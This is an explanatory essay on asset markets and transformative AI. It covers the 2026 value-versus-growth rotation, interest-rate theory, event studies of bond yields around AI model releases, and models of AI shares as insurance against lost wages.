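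The rotation reached well beyond these two indexes. The S&P 500 returned 8.4%, but a version that gives every company the same weight returned 15.2%, so the typical large company did better than the largest ones. Value shares also led among small US companies, by 16.4% to 8.1%. Carlson (2026) notes in *A Strange Year in the Stock Market* that cheap small companies abroad were ahead too.

### Did investors turn away from AI?

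Technology shares in the Growth index lost 8.9%, while those in the Value index returned 100.2% and supplied 11 points of that index's 23.7% return. Since they doubled, they must have made up about 11% of the Value index. The other 89% supplied the remaining 12.7 points, a return of about 14%. Without its technology shares, the Value index would still have beaten the Growth index by about 20 points, but a large part of the year's rotation was between technology companies.

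This arithmetic is rough because the index provider re-sorts shares between the Value and Growth indexes every June, so the 23.7% is the return on a changing list of companies. A share that has become expensive can move from Value to Growth, and its later gains or losses then count toward Growth.

Foreign stock returns are also evidence against a general flight from AI in 2026. The stock markets of South Korea and Taiwan depend heavily on AI companies. By mid-November both had fallen far from their peaks, but their funds still had the highest returns for the year among the 46 country funds that Carlson compared.

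Some of the year's winners had little to do with AI. Energy was the best sector outside technology. Its share prices rose 38.1% in a year when war with Iran disrupted energy supplies, a shock Axios was reporting by May. Consumer staples, such as food and soap, rose 18.7%. Investors were paying much more than before for each dollar of consumer staples companies' expected profits, and much less for each dollar of technology companies' profits. Carlson thinks they either doubted the technology profits or feared a crash and paid extra for safety. Neither explanation would mean that consumer staples companies had become more productive. Investors may also have reacted to the November midterm elections, although Bank of America dates the "dramatic" move into value stocks to October.

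Higher interest rates probably contributed too, because they hurt shares priced for fast growth most. If the required return rises from 8% to 8.3%, a share priced for 6% growth loses 13% of its price and one priced for 2% growth loses 5%. The inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year US government bonds rose about that much in ten days in November, from 2.63% to 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 9.7% that month. Lichtenberg reports that worries about AI and the chipmaker Nvidia led the selling, so interest rates were at most part of the cause.

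### Vanguard's ranking after one year

In December 2025, Vanguard ranked US value shares above US technology shares, and value shares have since done better. Its first choice, high-quality bonds, did worse as yields rose during 2026. A rise of one percentage point in the yield on a ten-year bond lowers its price by about 8%. The ranking covers five to ten years, so one year's results neither prove nor refute it.

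Vanguard expected profits to pass from AI's suppliers to its users, but nearly half of the Value index's return came from technology shares, and energy shares gained from a war. The equal-weighted S&P 500 fits Vanguard's account better because its gains were spread across many ordinary companies. But those companies' shares could also have risen because they were cheap, or because investors wanted something safer than technology.

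The late 1990s show that one year of stock returns is weak evidence of a new technology's future. Growth stocks beat value stocks by 26 percentage points in 1999, but the gains for internet suppliers ended within months. Although value stocks led in 2000, later productivity growth showed that the technology had not failed.

### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Government bond prices are a better guide than share prices to investors' beliefs about the whole economy, because the bonds pay the same amount whichever AI company succeeds. The most useful are Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield directly measures the real interest rate.

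People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and some will want to borrow against their future income. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates rise until the two balance. The simplest version of this idea is the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person. The letter $\rho$ (rho) measures impatience, the extra return people want for waiting even if they expect to be no richer. The letter $\gamma$ (gamma) measures how much people want to smooth their consumption over time. If gamma is 2, for example, an extra dollar becomes about 2% less valuable to people when their consumption rises by 1%.

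With impatience of 1% a year and a gamma of 1, growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, the rate would be 31%. No rich country has had long-term real rates anywhere near that level.

Uncertainty pulls the other way. Someone who might be rich or poor in ten years has a reason to save in case things go badly, and more saving lowers interest rates. When growth varies around its average in a bell curve, the rule becomes

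$$r = \rho + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 v$$

where $v$ is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. If gamma is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, uncertainty lowers the rate by only 0.08 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it lowers the rate by 2 points, which is enough to cancel the effect of an extra point of expected growth.

The effect of a possible catastrophe on interest rates depends on whether people would survive it. If everyone might die, people have less reason to save, so a 2% yearly risk of extinction adds about 2 percentage points to rates. If people would survive but be much poorer, they want safe savings to live on, and rates fall. An AI that ruined most people's wages would lower rates in this way.

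Share prices are harder to interpret, even without any risk of catastrophe. With impatience of 1% and a gamma of 2, a rise in growth from 1% to 2% raises the required return from 3% to 5%. The gap between the required return and growth, which sets the share price, widens from 2 to 3 percentage points. The price falls from 50 to 33 times the yearly payout, even though every company's future payouts have gone up. With a gamma below 1, the same news would raise the price.

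### The bond market's vote against explosive growth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this theory in *AGI and the EMH* to test whether markets expected transformative AI soon. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect what investors know.) They argued that people who expected such AI soon mostly expected either explosive growth or human extinction, and that both prospects should raise long-term real interest rates. Because real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was making an enormous mistake.

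In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia had tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They measured real rates mainly with inflation-linked bonds, whereas earlier researchers had subtracted a guess about inflation from ordinary bond yields. The data cover only a few decades, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily and provide very few independent cases.

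They also compared real rates with professional forecasts of growth in a larger group of countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 points, or about half a point on average. The direction was the same in every comparison, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. Government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks also affect rates.

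The half-point average implies that an explosion in growth would be much easier to see in bond prices than a boom. If expected growth rose from 2% to 30%, real rates would rise by about 15 points, which would be obvious. A rise to only 4% would add about one point, and real rates can move that far for many other reasons. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin says he thinks even 5% growth would be hard to see in interest rates, and that the test mainly rules out investors being confident of something like 30% growth within the next couple of decades.

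### Where long-term real rates stand

The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. In March, when the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, Halperin described it as the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range.

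With impatience of 1% and a gamma of 1, a rate of 2.9% corresponds to growth of 1.9% per person, close to the American average of the past 150 years. But if the whole rise in the rate since 2022 came from hopes of faster growth, the half-point average would imply that investors had added about 2.5 points to their growth forecast. The current rate is therefore consistent with investors expecting either ordinary growth or a strong boom.

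Other evidence makes AI an unlikely explanation for most of the rise. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimates the neutral rate, which is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. By these estimates, the rate has risen by about one percentage point from its low in 2020 or 2021. Most of that rise came between 2021 and 2023, so much of it happened before most investors had thought about generative AI. Over the three days around each of 26 dates when AI companies released major models, the neutral rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

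In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) found that the rise in ten-year Treasury yields since late February 2026 was mostly a rise in real yields, not in expected inflation. The economist Tom Lawler attributes much of the year's rise to higher expected short-term rates, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates high because of the energy shock, because AI companies are borrowing so much to build data centres, or because they think productivity will grow faster. Yields alone don't show which of these reasons apply.

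### What happens when a new model comes out

One way to separate AI from everything else that moves interest rates is to look only at the weeks around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) do this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The July 2026 version of the paper tracks US government bond yields for 30 trading days, or about six weeks, before and after each release.

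Bond yields fell around AI model releases. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points for some longer-term bonds, and it lasted at least six weeks. It began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers often get a model early. Yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) fell along with ordinary ones, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

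Bond prices rise when yields fall. A bond that pays $100 in 20 years costs $61.03 at a yield of 2.5% and $62.23 at 2.4%. Investors were willing to pay about 2% more for such a bond around the release dates.

To test whether chance could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi picked 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the changes in yields around them. They also adjusted for testing many bonds. For a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side, chance would produce a change this extreme about 4% of the time. For the full window the figure was 13%, which is not strong evidence against chance.

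They then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. After 17 of the releases, forecasters expected general AI sooner than before, and after 13 they expected it later. Yields fell clearly around the first group but showed no reliable change around the second. Shares reacted less than bonds, and neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved unusually over the full window in either group.

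A weakness of the study is that many of the release dates are close together. Sixteen of the 30 are in 2025, so every trading day that year was within six weeks of at least one release. Andrews and Farboodi assume that the effects of overlapping releases add up. The result holds when they drop any single release, and its direction stays the same when they drop two or three. Still, with so few days away from a release for comparison, it is hard to be sure how much of a fall is due to AI.

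### From "no" to "maybe"

The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), and the September 2025 version covered fewer releases. In both, Andrews and Farboodi used a model in which one typical person represents all investors. In that model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Marginal Revolution shared the study in a 2025 post, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, and answered the title's question "No".

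By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had almost reversed their conclusion. They now think the results suggest that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Yields fell in both versions of the paper, but the later version links the falls to good news about AI progress and gives more weight to other explanations.

The size of the effect is a good reason to doubt the original interpretation. With a gamma of 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Thirty releases would have lowered it by almost 1.5 points, leaving investors expecting hardly any growth. It would be odd for them to conclude this from improving AI models while paying very high prices for shares.

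The new interpretation also has a gap. If faster AI progress lowers yields, disappointing progress should raise them, but it did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were good news in some respects. Around those 13 dates, the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 still rose slightly on average.

### Why might good news about AI lower yields?

AI may make the US government a safer borrower. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from official estimates that if productivity grows by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected for ten years, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, while the spending required by existing law falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, and most of the extra revenue is available to pay bondholders. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth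 would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt, about 4% of its market value.

The logic is sound, but the amounts are doubtful. The implied fall in yields is given as 0.70 percentage points in one place and 1.01 in another. Congress might also spend the windfall, as it did when it cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. If investors had come to see the government as a safer borrower, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price around the releases.

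Fear for jobs could also lower yields, because people who think AI may take their work have a reason to save more and to choose safer investments. PIMCO, a large bond fund manager, favours both this explanation and the one about public finances. It found that a long-term real rate fell by a total of about one percentage point on 43 days when AI companies released models, although that rate rose by about one point over the whole period since January 2023. Like Vanguard, PIMCO has an interest in good news about the bond funds it sells. Its total is also about three times as large as Christensen and Rudebusch's, partly because PIMCO uses more dates and a rate that includes compensation for the risk of holding long bonds.

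The third possibility is that AI's profits go mainly to people who are already rich. They save a larger share of extra income than others do, and some of those savings end up in government bonds, so yields could fall even if investors expected faster economic growth.

All three explanations have to account for a finding in Björkegren (2026), *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. He added open models, which anyone can download and run, such as those from Meta and Alibaba, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models, which only their owners can run, and rose by about 0.1 points around releases of open ones. The effect across all releases was close to zero.

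This difference could reflect who investors expect to gain. A closed model brings profits to its owner, while an open one spreads the benefits and may lead many firms to borrow to pay for their own computers. But the two kinds of model use similar technology, and such a clear difference might also come from other events near the release dates. Björkegren found no clear difference between models that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, which is the division that matters most in Andrews and Farboodi's study. As long as the two studies disagree about which releases matter, the bond evidence is too fragile to support a conclusion about AI.

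### Shares as insurance against lost wages

If AI might take over most paid work, workers could try to offset the loss by owning shares in the companies that profit from AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) explores how this would affect share prices. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and the preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest.

The paper models a sudden leap in AI that raises total output by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household can consume only three-quarters as much as before. Chen's model assumes a risk aversion (gamma) of 4, which makes an extra dollar worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before ($0.75^{-4}$). Payouts from AI shares rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while payouts from other shares rise by only a fifth. AI shares therefore pay best when the household most needs money,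 so people will pay extra for them, as they do for insurance.

| Chance of the leap each year | Price of AI shares, in years of payouts | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

If an AI leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares with the same payout. If one leap in five would also kill everyone, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 years of payouts, because investors who die can't benefit from the shares as insurance.

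If this is right, high prices for AI shares could reflect fear as well as hope, and buyers should expect low returns in ordinary years, as in Kogan and colleagues' model of growth stocks. But Chen's model shows only that the demand for insurance could be large, and investors who expected high profits would pay high prices too. Nvidia's shares did not react unusually to news of faster AI progress, which is a little surprising if people hold them as insurance against it.

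The insurance would also be incomplete, because ordinary savers can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. Picking the right listed company is hard too. In 2026, technology shares in the Value index doubled, while those in the Growth index lost 9%. People with few savings can't buy much insurance of any kind, and they often depend most on wages.

Land and raw materials are other candidates, since AI can't easily make more of them. Chow and colleagues point out that the prices of both could soar if they became the scarce inputs, but that higher interest rates would push those prices down.

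Government transfers could compensate households for losses that private insurance can't cover. In Chen's more extreme example, output rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves. If the government takes 30% of what AI's owners consume and loses about a quarter of the revenue to waste, the household still ends up with about 3.5 times what it had before, because there is so much more to share. This assumes that a government could collect such a tax from the people who owned most of the economy.

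### Why prices might miss a transformation

Bond yields hardly move when investors think explosive growth is possible but unlikely. Suppose the real interest rate is normally 2%, but growth of 30% would push it to 31%. If investors were sure this would happen in the last two of the next ten years, the ten-year yield would be 7.2%. If they gave it a one-in-ten chance, the yield would be only 2.4%. Many people would call a one-in-ten chance of explosive growth within a decade an extraordinary belief, yet it would raise the yield by only 0.4 percentage points, less than yields rise in some ordinary years.

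The theory that links growth to interest rates could also fail if transformative AI creates new kinds of goods. A post on Marginal Revolution, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". People might get more of what they already buy, or things that no one can buy today. If AI led to a treatment that added 20 healthy years to life, many people would want to save for it, however rich they expected to be. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods of this kind could leave interest rates unchanged.

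In models by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, the effect of transformative AI on interest rates depends on who gains from it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that the people who own the most when transformative AI arrives will control the most AI labour. Households then compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. His 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), assumes that only some investors gain. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If both sets of assumptions are reasonable, a low interest rate is weaker evidence against transformative AI than Chow and colleagues first argued.

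Interest rates may also stay steady even when people have strong beliefs about AI, because hopes and fears can offset each other. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* describes some households that spend more because they expect to be richer, which pushes rates up, and others that worry about their jobs or their children's prospects, which pushes rates down.

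Finally, the market could be wrong. Investors who think so can bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds, but they may lose money for years before others agree with them, and few professional fund managers could keep their clients that long. If these investors expect AI to make everyone rich, their winnings will arrive when they need the money least. Those who expect extinction can profit only if other investors become frightened first.

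Technology companies are betting far more heavily on AI than the bond market seems to be. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model that estimates how much growth would justify this spending. Even in a scenario well short of a transformation, the AI sector grows from about 3% to 8% of GDP by 2030, while interest rates rise only moderately because uncertainty leads people to save more. Halperin also thinks that neither the companies nor the bond market has to be badly wrong, because a boom like that of the late 1990s could make AI companies a great deal of money without bringing 30% growth.
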